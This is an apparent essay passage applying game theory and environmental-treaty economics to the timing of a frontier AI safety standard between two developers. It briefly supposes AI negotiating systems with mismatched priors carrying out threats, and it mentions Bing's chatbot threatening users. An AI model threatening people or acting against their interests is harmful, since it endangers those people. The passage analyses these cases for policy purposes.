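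Agreement can fail if the parties' priors differ. Oyama and Tercieux (2005), in *On the Strategic Impact of an Event under Non-Common Priors*, give an example that is easy to adapt to two parties, X and Y. Suppose both put the danger at 0.6, so each skips the standard if it thinks the other will skip with probability above 0.6. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that one of them will secretly skip regardless, perhaps because its government has ordered it to ignore the standard.

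Each party's information about this places it on a rung of a ladder. The secret skipper, if there is one, is on rung 0. A party on any higher rung knows only that the other is one rung below or one rung above it. So a party on rung 1 suspects that the other is the secret skipper. A party on rung 2 knows that the other is not the secret skipper, but thinks the other may suspect it of being one.

If the parties share a common prior over where they are on this ladder, the rung below can be only very slightly more likely than the rung above. A party on rung 1 then thinks there is about a 50% chance that the other is the secret skipper. That is less than 60%, so it can still adopt, and the refusal to adopt doesn't spread further up the ladder.

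With disputed priors, each party can think that the rung below is 1.5 times as likely as the rung above. A party on rung 1 then assigns a probability of just over 0.6 to the other being the secret skipper, so it skips. A party on rung 2 assigns the same probability to the other being on rung 1 and therefore skipping, so it skips too. The same reasoning applies at every higher rung. Two parties on rungs 50 and 51 will therefore both skip, even though both know that neither is the secret skipper, know that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels.

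A common prior could produce the same beliefs on every rung only if the parties were very unlikely to be on the ladder at all, with a chance of about 0.3% in this example. When the parties have different priors, a breakdown that would be rare under a common prior can become certain.

Oyama and Tercieux generalize the point in a companion paper, *Robust Equilibria under Non-Common Priors* (2005). When priors can differ by any amount, an equilibrium is robust in almost all games only if it is the only *rationalizable* outcome, the one left after repeatedly removing choices that no reasonable belief could justify. In an assurance game, adopting and skipping both survive this process for each party, so neither joint adoption nor joint skipping is robust. Joint skipping is robust in a prisoner's dilemma, and joint adoption is robust when the penalty for skipping is above 2, because each party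 then adopts regardless of what it expects the other to do. Parties who already agree about the danger therefore have a reason to want a strong penalty.

The theorem covers every possible arrangement of information, including very contrived ones, and real negotiators probably don't reason fifty levels deep. It shows that an agreement could unravel, not that it is likely to. Joint adoption is also robust again if the disagreement is limited so that neither party's prior for any state is more than r times the other's. This holds when both put the probability of danger at 0.6 and r is below 1.5, or when both put it at 0.8 and r is below 2.5. X's original prior for danger was three times Y's. But r also applies to beliefs about what each party has seen, which are much harder to compare.

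### Do people unravel?

Szkup and Trevino, in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, tested the theory of global games on 202 New York University undergraduates in 14 sessions. Each student played 50 rounds with the same partner. In every round, the computer drew a value θ that averaged 50, and each student saw a private reading of it. Students then chose between a safe action, which paid 0, and a risky action, which cost 18 tokens and paid θ if it succeeded. When θ was between 0 and 100, the risky action succeeded only if both partners chose it.

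As the theory predicts, most students chose the risky action only when their reading was above a cutoff. Students with a lower cutoff were more willing to rely on their partner. The best cutoff for the pair was 18, while the risk-dominant one was 36.

| Standard deviation of the readings' errors | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff | Observed cutoff when students also reported their beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
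| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

Students were boldest when their information was precise, although the theory predicted that precise information would make them more cautious. They earned an average of 34.5 tokens in that case, compared with a predicted 23.6. When students saw θ exactly, more than 77% used the best cutoff of 18.

The students' reported beliefs suggest why. Students estimated θ fairly well, but they thought their partners more likely to take the risky action than the theory implied when readings were precise, and less likely when readings were noisy. Their partners mostly behaved as the students expected. When information is precise, this resembles a q above 1/2 in Izmalkov and Yildiz's terms. Szkup and Trevino explain it differently, since their students all had the same prior. In their account, each student misjudged how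 the partner would use the information.

This is decent evidence that people don't automatically make the risk-dominant choice, and that a clear test could help parties coordinate as well as inform them. It is weaker evidence about rival AI developers, because the students had no history of mistrust and no reason to think their partners cared less than they did about the outcome. A precise test might make parties bolder if they trust each other, but more suspicious if they don't.

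### What a public statement can do

According to *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026), the basic lesson of the global games literature is that private information, however precise, need not produce coordination. Private messages need not produce it either. Oyama and Tercieux's ladder has the same structure as a 1989 puzzle by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two players confirm a plan by email and any message may get lost. However many confirmations they exchange, whoever sent the last one doesn't know whether it arrived.

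A public statement avoids this because everyone can see that everyone else has seen it. Morris and Shin use this shared awareness to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers say something obvious. Traders may learn little about the economy from the announcement, but they learn what other traders are likely to believe. An open letter such as *Pacing the Frontier* could likewise matter to people who already agreed with it, because they could see how many others did.

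Public information can also make joint adoption and joint skipping both possible again. Under a condition given by Yildiz, if public information reveals θ to within a standard error of 0.1, the global game argument guarantees a single outcome only if private readings have a standard error of about 0.035 or less. Having both outcomes possible is an improvement for parties whose low q would have led them to skip, but they still have to choose joint adoption.

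Promising to adopt is less helpful than it seems, because a party that secretly intends to skip still gains 2 if the other adopts, so it has a reason to make the same promise. Announcing an estimate of the danger may not help either, because the estimate may be insincere and the agreement theorem doesn't apply when priors differ. A sacrifice, such as delaying a training run or accepting a penalty, is more convincing. It can raise q if it shows a developer that a rival they had considered careless is at least as worried as they are.

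The parties can adopt a standard together without full common knowledge. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced this idea in 1989, and Kajii and Morris build on it. If it is common 0.4-belief that X and Y both put the danger at 0.6 or more, there is an equilibrium in which both adopt. A public statement could therefore make joint adoption possible even if it leaves each party with considerable doubt about the other.

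### AI systems that act for different developers

Developers may eventually have AI systems negotiate or respond to threats on their behalf. If two such systems have different priors, their interaction can lead to outcomes that neither developer wanted, even if each system is faithful to its own developer. Some AI researchers call the task of choosing compatible priors for these systems the *prior selection problem*.

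Suppose one system threatens another, and the target doesn't know whether the threatener has bound itself to follow through. The target loses 3 if it gives in and 10 if the threatener follows through, so it gives in if it thinks the probability that the threatener is bound is above 0.3. Following through hurts both, so the threatener binds itself only if it expects the target to give in. If both use a probability of 0.5, the target gives in, and if both use 0.2, the threatener doesn't bind itself. But if the threatener assumes that the target uses 0.5 when it really uses 0.2, the threatener binds itself, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat.

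Knowing more about the other system may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told language models who they were playing coordination games with, such as a copy of themselves or a person. This changed the models' beliefs about their partner but had little effect on how well they coordinated.

X and Y can't choose their beliefs, but two developers have some control over how their systems form beliefs. They could agree in advance on a method for calculating certain probabilities from data that both systems can see. Averaging the probabilities that the systems report would work less well, because the target of a threat gains by understating how credible it finds the threat. Setting the prior of a neural network is also hard, because its "beliefs" may be a complicated property of the whole system. Developers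 who can coordinate this closely might be able to deploy a single system together, which would avoid the problem. An agreed method seems most useful to developers who can't do that but can settle the rules for a few high-stakes encounters.

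## A standard now, after a test, or never

X and Y can adopt the standard now, adopt it only if the test indicates danger, or never adopt it. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, at first for forests and wilderness, and some have recently applied the same reasoning to AI.

### Option value

The French economist Claude Henry considered a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. The forest's future value was uncertain, so a planner might compare the road with the forest's expected value. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry proved that planners who reason this way make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

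An example with invented figures shows why. The road is worth 6, and the forest will turn out to be worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The forest's expected value is 5, so a planner who must decide now does better by building. A planner who can first find out what the forest is worth will build if it is worth 0 and preserve it if it is worth 10, which yields 8 on average. Building at once therefore gives up 2, minus any loss the delay would have caused.

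*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes a similar argument about developing wild land. A planner who preserves the land can still develop it later, but can't get the wilderness back after developing it. The OECD defines "quasi-option value", or *option value* for short, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

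People who want an early AI standard can use this argument. A developer that holds back a model can still release it next year, but deploying an unsafe model may be as irreversible as building the road, especially if its weights are public.

People who want to wait can also argue from irreversibility, because a standard may be hard to undo. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, for example when the policy requires equipment that has only one use. A company that pauses may never regain its lead, especially if a rival deploys first. A badly chosen rule can also outlast the reasons for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that policymakers' early choices can create "enduring path dependencies".

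An expiry date would make a standard easier to undo, but it would also give developers a reason to put off building expensive safeguards if they doubt the standard will still exist in two years. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* explains that firms are especially sensitive to risk when they can't recover an investment, so a stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than a tax incentive does.

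Option value can favor either acting early or waiting, depending on the numbers in each case. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that even the original argument for caution can fail, for example when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. With pollution that builds up over time, lasting damage is a reason to cut emissions early, but money spent on cleaner equipment can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait.

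### What waiting is worth to X and Y

Assume for now that an outside authority enforces the standard, that all the danger comes after the test, and that the standard lowers each party's payoff by 1 no matter when it starts. Adopting it now is then worth −1 to each party, and never adopting it is worth −10p.

If the parties adopt it only after an alarm, they pay 1 whenever the alarm sounds, which has a probability of 0.2 + 0.6p. They lose 10 if the danger is real and the test misses it, which has a probability of 0.2p. Waiting is therefore worth

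−(0.2 + 0.6p) − 10 × 0.2p = −0.2 − 2.6p.

| Choice | Value to X (p = 0.6) | Value to Y (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard now | −1 | −1 |
| Standard only after an alarm | −1.76 | −0.72 |
| No standard | −6 | −2 |

X wants the standard now and Y wants to wait, but both prefer either option to no standard. Waiting is best for anyone whose p is between about 0.03 and 0.31. Below that range, the danger is too small to justify even a standard that starts only after an alarm. Above it, the risk of missing a real danger is too large to justify waiting.

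The test is useful to Y because its result can change whether Y wants the standard. A clean result would lower Y's estimate to 0.06, and Y would then prefer no standard. Waiting gives Y a 0.68 chance of saving about 0.41, an option value of 0.28. X would still want the standard after a clean result, because its estimate would be 0.27 and the standard is worth having at any estimate above 0.1. So the test has no option value for X. X would lose 0.76 by waiting only because Y would refuse the standard after a clean result. X loses more by waiting than Y gains, so X could pay Y to agree now and leave both better off.

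A better test could also end the disagreement. Suppose that, like the 80% test, it is equally accurate whether or not the next generation is dangerous. Y would wait for any test that was more than about 69% accurate, and X for any that was more than about 93% accurate, so they would disagree only about tests between those two levels. A perfect test would give X 0.40 more, and Y 0.52 more, than each gets from its preferred timing now. Both should therefore be willing to help pay for better tests, even while they argue about the standard.

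### Danger that arrives before the evidence

Some of the danger may come before the test. If a share f of it does, waiting is worth 8pf less, because an alarm would come too late to prevent that part. For Y, waiting is then worth −0.72 − 1.6f. Y too prefers the standard now if f is more than 0.175, because waiting is then worth less than −1, the value of adopting the standard now.

| Share of the danger that falls before the test | Estimates of danger at which waiting is best |
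|---|---|
| None | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| 17.5% | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| 67.5% or more | None |

In the last row, the only sensible choices are to adopt the standard now or never.

Y could therefore change its mind about timing just by expecting the danger sooner, without becoming more worried overall. This may matter for real negotiations, because recent evidence has changed opinions about the speed of AI progress more than opinions about how dangerous AI is. Someone who still thinks catastrophe is unlikely might accept an early standard after concluding that the relevant models will arrive before good tests for them.

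### If nobody can enforce the standard

Without enforcement, X may have to accept Y's timing. Y would break an early agreement, so X would skip the standard too and expect an outcome worth −6. After an alarm, the standard would be self-enforcing, so waiting would be worth −1.76 to X if each party then trusted the other to adopt it.

A clean result would also turn Y against a standard adopted early. Y would then gain about 2.4 by skipping the standard while X adopted it, so the penalty of 1 that holds Y before the test would no longer be enough. X would also be in a prisoner's dilemma by then, though a penalty of about 0.3 would hold it. An early standard therefore needs a penalty large enough to hold both parties after a clean test, when they will feel the least need for the standard.

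### Learning by waiting

X and Y learn everything from one test, whereas the society in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) learns gradually. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming.

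In their model, a sector should switch once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That expected loss is

(probability that a disaster is coming) × (rate at which it would arrive) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (loss from being stuck).

At first the probability of disaster is high, so only the sectors with the least to lose should switch. The others follow as confidence grows, and adoption usually starts slowly and then accelerates. In one numerical example, the probability of disaster starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors that had switched would be stuck with the new technology. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

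Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so potential damage grows as fast as capability. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the technology's total value, so a short delay loses relatively little. But if the damage in a sector is smaller than what the new technology produces there, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

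Private firms in this model adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform might profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax across sectors can slow adoption but can't change the order. A government could instead let low-risk sectors adopt freely and bar high-risk ones from adopting until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this policy is better than no regulation.

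The paper gives society a single prior, but its learning rule can also be applied to two parties with different priors. With the numbers above, the odds of disaster fall by about 5% with each year that passes without one. X's odds start at six times Y's, so X would need about 36 such years to become as confident as Y was at the start. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) If learning is this slow, it isn't practical to wait for experience to bring the parties together.

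The model is more useful for its reasoning than for its dates. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the parameters are hugely uncertain, and the world has not followed anything like a 40-year schedule. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), at least 700 million people were already using leading AI systems every week. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate however little it uses the technology.

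### Learning by using

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) questions that last assumption. Gans calls the process in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning" and compares it with "learning by doing", in which people discover harms only by using the technology.

Suppose a planner, like X, thinks a new AI system has a 0.6 probability of being harmful. The system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but if it is harmful it also does damage of 2 in each period. Using it for one period is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so a planner with nothing to learn would reject it. But one period of full use reveals whether it is harmful. The planner has a 0.4 chance of finding that it is harmless and gaining another 1 in the second period. If later benefits count as much as earlier ones, trying the system is therefore worth −0.2 + 0.4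 = 0.2. Even a fairly pessimistic planner should release the system to learn about it.

This works only if the planner can withdraw the system. If release is permanent, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in each period, or 0.4 in total, and should not release the system. Gans finds that a slightly less pessimistic planner might still want a limited permanent release. The table summarizes how the chance to learn changes early adoption. An "optimist" is a planner who would adopt the system even without learning more.

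| How the planner learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster or unchanged for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans also points out that lab tests can miss how people adapt. A study might find that AI makes student assessment harder and reduces motivation, but miss the new ways of learning that students develop over several years. Regulators who relied on that study could delay something useful.

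How well this applies to a frontier safety standard depends on the harm. Gans mainly has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can suffer for a while and then respond to. Nobody can learn from a loss of human control over AI and then withdraw the system. In X and Y's terms, learning by doing means that some of the danger comes before the evidence, and if enough of it does, waiting is not the best choice for anyone. Learning by doing is therefore a good argument for releasing systems early when their harms are recoverable, but it gives little reason to postpone a standard on catastrophic risks.

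In a second model, Gans finds that rules applied after harm occurs, particularly legal liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But liability has the same limit as Tan's penalty on the first to deploy, since no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues attribute the "evidence dilemma" to AI capabilities improving rapidly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Several companies faced a version of the dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards. In effect, they acted as if the tests had found the danger, which makes sense when unneeded safeguards would do much less harm than missing a real danger.

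The International AI Safety Report does not recommend specific policies, and the people who worked on it disagree about policy. Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor were in its writing group, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Each has taken a position in the dispute over how much evidence a government needs before it acts, so a shared review of the evidence has not settled it.

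*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several calls to wait for more evidence. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, he said the approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued for keeping the existing rules until people understand what risks AI adds beyond those of other computer systems. Bommasani and 16 coauthors wrote that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Option value supports a version of that last claim, since a rule that is hard to reverse needs a stronger justification. But a demand for proof doesn't account for how reversible the harm is, which also matters.

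Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed. Companies publish selectively, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and a record of success can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. Companies also have a legal reason not to look for danger, because an engineer's written warning can become evidence in a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues compare the calls for delay to earlier campaigns by industries that demanded more research on tobacco, acid rain and climate change to put off regulation. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that the people now asking for evidence are wrong.

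Casper and colleagues' more useful argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, while *process* regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, have outsiders assess the risks, and report serious incidents. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, and the United Kingdom and the United States one each.

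X and Y's payoffs support this argument. Y prefers to wait because it expects to see the test result in time. If Y thought there was more than about a 22% chance that the result would come too late to prevent any of the danger, it would want the standard now. A party that sincerely wants to wait for evidence should therefore insist on rules that make sure the evidence arrives in time.

Developers may object that reporting requirements are burdensome and could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised many of these steps, and that any stricter rules would follow because policymakers found the information persuasive. This seems right if people can agree on what the information means. A developer that expects regulators to overreact to ambiguous findings would still have a reason to resist.

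The two sides have moved closer on this point. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, write that policy should help generate evidence as well as draw on it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to speed up the gathering of evidence. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether to restrict development or release before the evidence is clear.

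### Resilience instead of early restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most early restrictions. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, rejects the kind of calculation that X and Y make. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but AI catastrophe has no comparable record, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider the estimates too poorly grounded to guide policy. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

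A party can refuse to use probabilities and still have reason to adopt the standard now. In X and Y's table, adopting it now limits the largest possible loss to 1 instead of 10, so a party that only wanted to avoid the worst outcome would do so. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably dispute these payoffs. They think limiting powerful AI to a few companies would make everyone depend on the same models and safeguards, and could make a catastrophe more likely.

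The payoffs assume that the standard removes all the danger. X would prefer a partly effective standard to none only if it removed at least a sixth of the danger, and Y only if it removed at least half. Someone who doubts that restrictions work can therefore reject a standard without thinking the danger is negligible.

Their alternative is *resilience*, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. They recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and stronger defenses against cyberattacks. They call many of these "no regret" policies because they would help whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or a superintelligence. They are more cautious about measures that could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as encouraging open model releases, and want policymakers to be ready to change course.

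Their later essay, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), argues that restrictions would gain little time. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. The essay also describes how American officials tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and commerce. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers had the advantage for a time on the early internet, and that government action might have reduced the harm. They also accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

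This is a strong case against relying on restrictions to stop misuse, since defenders can protect hospitals and power grids whichever model an attacker uses. The case is weaker when the danger is losing control of AI, because a few months' delay might be valuable if developers used it to fix the problem, and it's unclear which defenses would still work against a much more capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that risk as speculative, meaning that it might be zero and that research could help to find out, as when further measurements ruled out an asteroid impact that astronomers had given a 2% chance. Waiting has option value when research can resolve the uncertainty. But Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that evidence will ever reconcile the two worldviews, so the same findings might reassure only one side.

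Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build the capacity to regulate now, even if they don't yet know which rules they will need. X and Y's plan to adopt the standard after an alarm requires the same preparation, because someone has to run the test and the standard has to be ready to take effect in time. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. If the parties could not put the standard in place after an alarm, Y's plan to wait would be worth −2, the same as having no standard, instead of −0.72.

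## Agreeing before anyone knows who will lose

Y wanted to wait for the test because a clean result would spare it an unnecessary standard. The calculation left out the risk that evidence gained by waiting would also show the parties which of them a rule would hurt, and that those parties would then refuse it.

### News that destroys insurance

Suppose two companies each have assets worth 100, and exactly one of them, with equal chances for each, will lose 64. Both are risk-averse, so they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average, and each values its assets at their square root. Without an agreement, a company ends up with either 100 (which it values at 10) or 36 (which it values at 6). The average value is 8, so it would be just as happy with a certain 64. If the companies agree to split the loss, each is sure of 68, so the agreement is worth 4 to each.

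The two companies can make this agreement only while neither knows who will lose. Once they find out, the lucky company has no reason to hand over 32. Each would therefore pay up to 4 to delay the news until they have signed.

This is the *Hirshleifer effect*. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, studied a whole market instead of two companies. People trade claims to corn that pay out only in certain states of the world, such as a good or a bad harvest. Hirshleifer found that risk-averse people would pay an outsider who knew which state was coming to keep quiet until they had traded. But if people can use the news to produce more, that gain may outweigh the insurance they lose by hearing it before they trade.

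The two companies also have to agree about the odds. If each thinks it has less than a 44% chance of losing, neither will agree to split the loss equally. Below 37.5%, they won't share even a small part of it, and would rather bet against each other on who will lose. Hirshleifer also made an exception for people whose beliefs differ. Each expects public news to prove him right, so they may spend too much on producing it. His example is a horse race that costs $100 to run and gives society information worth $5. An owner who expects to win $90 by betting on his own horse wouldn't pay for the race alone, but several such owners would pay for it together.

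### The veil of uncertainty

The same idea appears in political theory. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, traces the phrase *veil of uncertainty* to Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who used it in 1985 to explain how a society can agree on a constitution. People behind the veil don't know which of them a rule will favor, so each has a reason to choose a rule they could accept in any position. The political scientist Oran Young applied this idea to environmental treaties, arguing that countries should find it easier to agree before they know what each will gain or lose.

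The economist Richard Cooper drew the opposite conclusion from the history of treaties against contagious diseases. Governments disagreed about whether particular measures would work, and they cooperated only after most of that uncertainty was gone. The two arguments are compatible because Young is concerned with uncertainty about who will gain from a treaty, and Cooper with uncertainty about whether it will help anybody.

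Uncertainty about who will gain can also prevent agreement. *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009) cites work by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik on this problem in trade reforms that would benefit a country overall. Suppose five companies vote on a standard. Two know they will gain 4 each. Of the other three, one will gain 3 and two will lose 2 each, but nobody knows which. Each of the three expects to lose a third of a unit on average, so the standard fails by three votes to two. If they knew who would gain, it would pass by three to two. Uncertainty therefore helps agreement only if the parties who don't know whether they will gain or lose expect to gain on average.

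### Three countries and a treaty

Economists have worked out the effects of the veil most fully for environmental treaties. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Na and Shin (1998) argue that countries form coalitions more easily when they are similar, and that they are more similar before they learn how a problem affects each country. Early negotiations are therefore more likely to succeed, and better scientific information may do harm.

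Their model has three countries that decide whether to join a treaty and then how much pollution to cut. Finus and Pintassilgo, in a later paper also called *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, give a version that is easy to calculate. Each country's payoff is

(its benefit per unit) × (total cuts by all countries) − ½ × (its own cuts)².

Treaty members choose their cuts to maximize their combined payoff, and outsiders look after themselves. A treaty is *stable* if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The benefits per unit are 1, 2 and 3, but at first nobody knows which country has which. (The payoffs below are calculated from this formula and do not appear in the paper.)

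Before the countries find out who will lose, each expects a benefit of 2 per unit. If all three join, each cuts 6 units and expects a payoff of 18. A country that stayed out would also expect 18, but by assumption an indifferent country joins, so the treaty is stable, though only just. The total payoff is 54.

If the countries learn their benefits before deciding whether to join, the country with a benefit of 1 would get nothing from the full treaty and 10.5 by leaving it. No two-country treaty is stable either, so each country acts alone and the total falls to 29.

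The early treaty needs some way to keep its members from leaving once they learn their benefits, because the country that benefits least would then gain 10.5 by leaving. The model assumes members can't leave.

Finus and Pintassilgo found that payments from members that gain a lot to those that gain little can save the treaty even if the countries learn first. Under their "almost ideal sharing scheme", each member gets what it would get by leaving, plus a share of what remains. Leaving is worth 10.5, 18 and 22.5 to the three countries, or 51 altogether. The full treaty produces 54, enough to keep all three if the country that benefits most pays at least 10.5 to the one that benefits least.

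They also considered uncertainty about how much *everyone* benefits. Suppose the benefit per unit is equally likely to be 1 for all three countries or 3 for all three. The countries remain identical after they learn the benefit, so none has a new reason to leave, and they can cut more when cutting is worth more. Knowing the benefit raises the expected total from 54 to 67.5.

| What the countries don't know | Total payoff if they learn only after acting | If they learn after joining but before acting | If they learn before joining |
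|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits most, without payments between members | 54 | 54 | 29 |
| Who benefits most, with payments between members | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| How much they all benefit | 54 | 67.5 | 67.5 |

In this example, joining first and deciding how much to do after the evidence arrives is never worse than the alternatives. The countries decide whether to join before they know who will lose, and they can still use the evidence to decide how much to do.

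Finus and Pintassilgo find that with four or more countries, three join if they must decide before learning who benefits most, and only two join if they learn first. The veil still helps, but when there are many countries, most stay out either way. But if members can pay each other and there are at least ten countries, learning before joining gives the highest total payoff. This is because countries gain more from cooperating when they differ more, and payments allow larger treaties to share those gains.

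Learning has a different effect when the uncertainty is about who has the highest *costs*, because members who know their costs can give most of the work to whoever can do it most cheaply. Learning then always helps if members can pay each other. If they can't, learning after joining is best. Dellink and Finus (2012), in *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, used a richer climate model that includes payments and large differences between regions, and they also reached much more positive conclusions about learning.

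### When the danger is the same for everyone

Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, also study uncertainty about a danger that all countries share, but find that learning usually does harm. In their model, each country chooses whether to pollute. Polluting earns a country 1 but costs every country, including itself, γ. Because γ is less than 1, a country acting alone pollutes, even though all countries would be better off if none did.

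A treaty needs enough members that the damage they spare each other is worth at least what they give up. If γ is 0.3, four members save one another 1.2 for each unit of pollution they avoid, which is more than the 1 they give up, but three would save only 0.9. Each member of a four-country treaty stays because it knows the others would go back to polluting if it left. A fifth member would leave, because the treaty would survive without it. The stable number of members is therefore 1/γ, rounded up, so a worse danger (a higher γ) leads to a smaller treaty.

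Suppose there are 20 countries, and γ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Kolstad and Ulph's formulas give these results:

| When countries learn γ | Members if the danger is low | Members if it is high | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| After acting | 4 | 4 | −80 |
| Before joining | 10 | 2 | −86 |
| After joining but before acting | 2 | 2 | −91 |
| There is no treaty | 0 | 0 | −100 |

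If countries learn γ before joining, the average treaty is larger, but only two countries join when the danger is high and cooperation matters most. Learning after joining is even worse here. A treaty of five, for example, would be unstable because any member could leave and still rely on the others to stop polluting if the danger turned out to be high. If the danger is likely enough to be low, a second, larger treaty can also be stable, and it leads to a better outcome than learning before joining or not learning at all.

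When all countries face a common danger, learning helps in Finus and Pintassilgo's model but hurts in Kolstad and Ulph's, because countries have different options for responding to what they learn. They can adjust how much they cut emissions in the first model, but in the second each can only pollute or not, so the information mostly affects which countries join. AI standards can be adjusted in many ways, such as by requiring stricter security or longer tests, so the first, more optimistic model seems closer. But a choice between pausing and not pausing would resemble the second.

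Kolstad and Ulph's model has been simulated with 500,000 random sets of parameters. If countries don't mind risk, not learning gives the highest welfare in about 87% of cases, learning before joining in about 11%, and learning after joining in the rest.

Risk aversion reverses this ranking. When a country would be about equally happy with a certain 100 or an even chance of 50 or 200, learning before joining is already best in more cases than not learning. With very strong risk aversion, learning before joining is best in about 92% of cases and not learning in about 2%. Countries that fear the worst case are willing to stop polluting even in a small treaty, so members of a larger treaty can leave without ending it, and the treaty shrinks. An earlier working paper by Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph (2013) reported nearly the opposite, that learning can help when risk aversion is below a threshold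 and does harm above it. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on modeling details.

In Hirshleifer's market, by contrast, people's only reason to trade before the news arrived was that they disliked risk. They could insure one another because they would not all lose at once. Countries or companies can't insure one another against a catastrophe that would hit all of them equally.

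### Catastrophes with an unknown threshold

Experiments show another way uncertainty about a common danger can prevent cooperation. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe a study by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which groups of 10 people tried to avoid a catastrophe. Each person received €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on prevention, by buying up to 10 poker chips at €0.10 each and up to 10 more at €1 each. Every chip, at either price, paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, members proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

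Some groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips. The others knew only a range, within which every value was equally likely. Each version of the game had 10 groups.

| Threshold | Reduction in the buyer's own expected loss from one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 for the chip that reaches 150, otherwise nothing | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 40% |
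| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0% |

The middle column, calculated from the rules of the game, explains most of the pattern. A €1 chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. When the threshold was somewhere between 145 and 155, an extra chip within that range was worth more than this to its buyer. With the wider ranges it wasn't, because any one chip was unlikely to determine whether the group reached the threshold, so each person had a reason to leave the expensive chips to others. Uncertainty had turned something like an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

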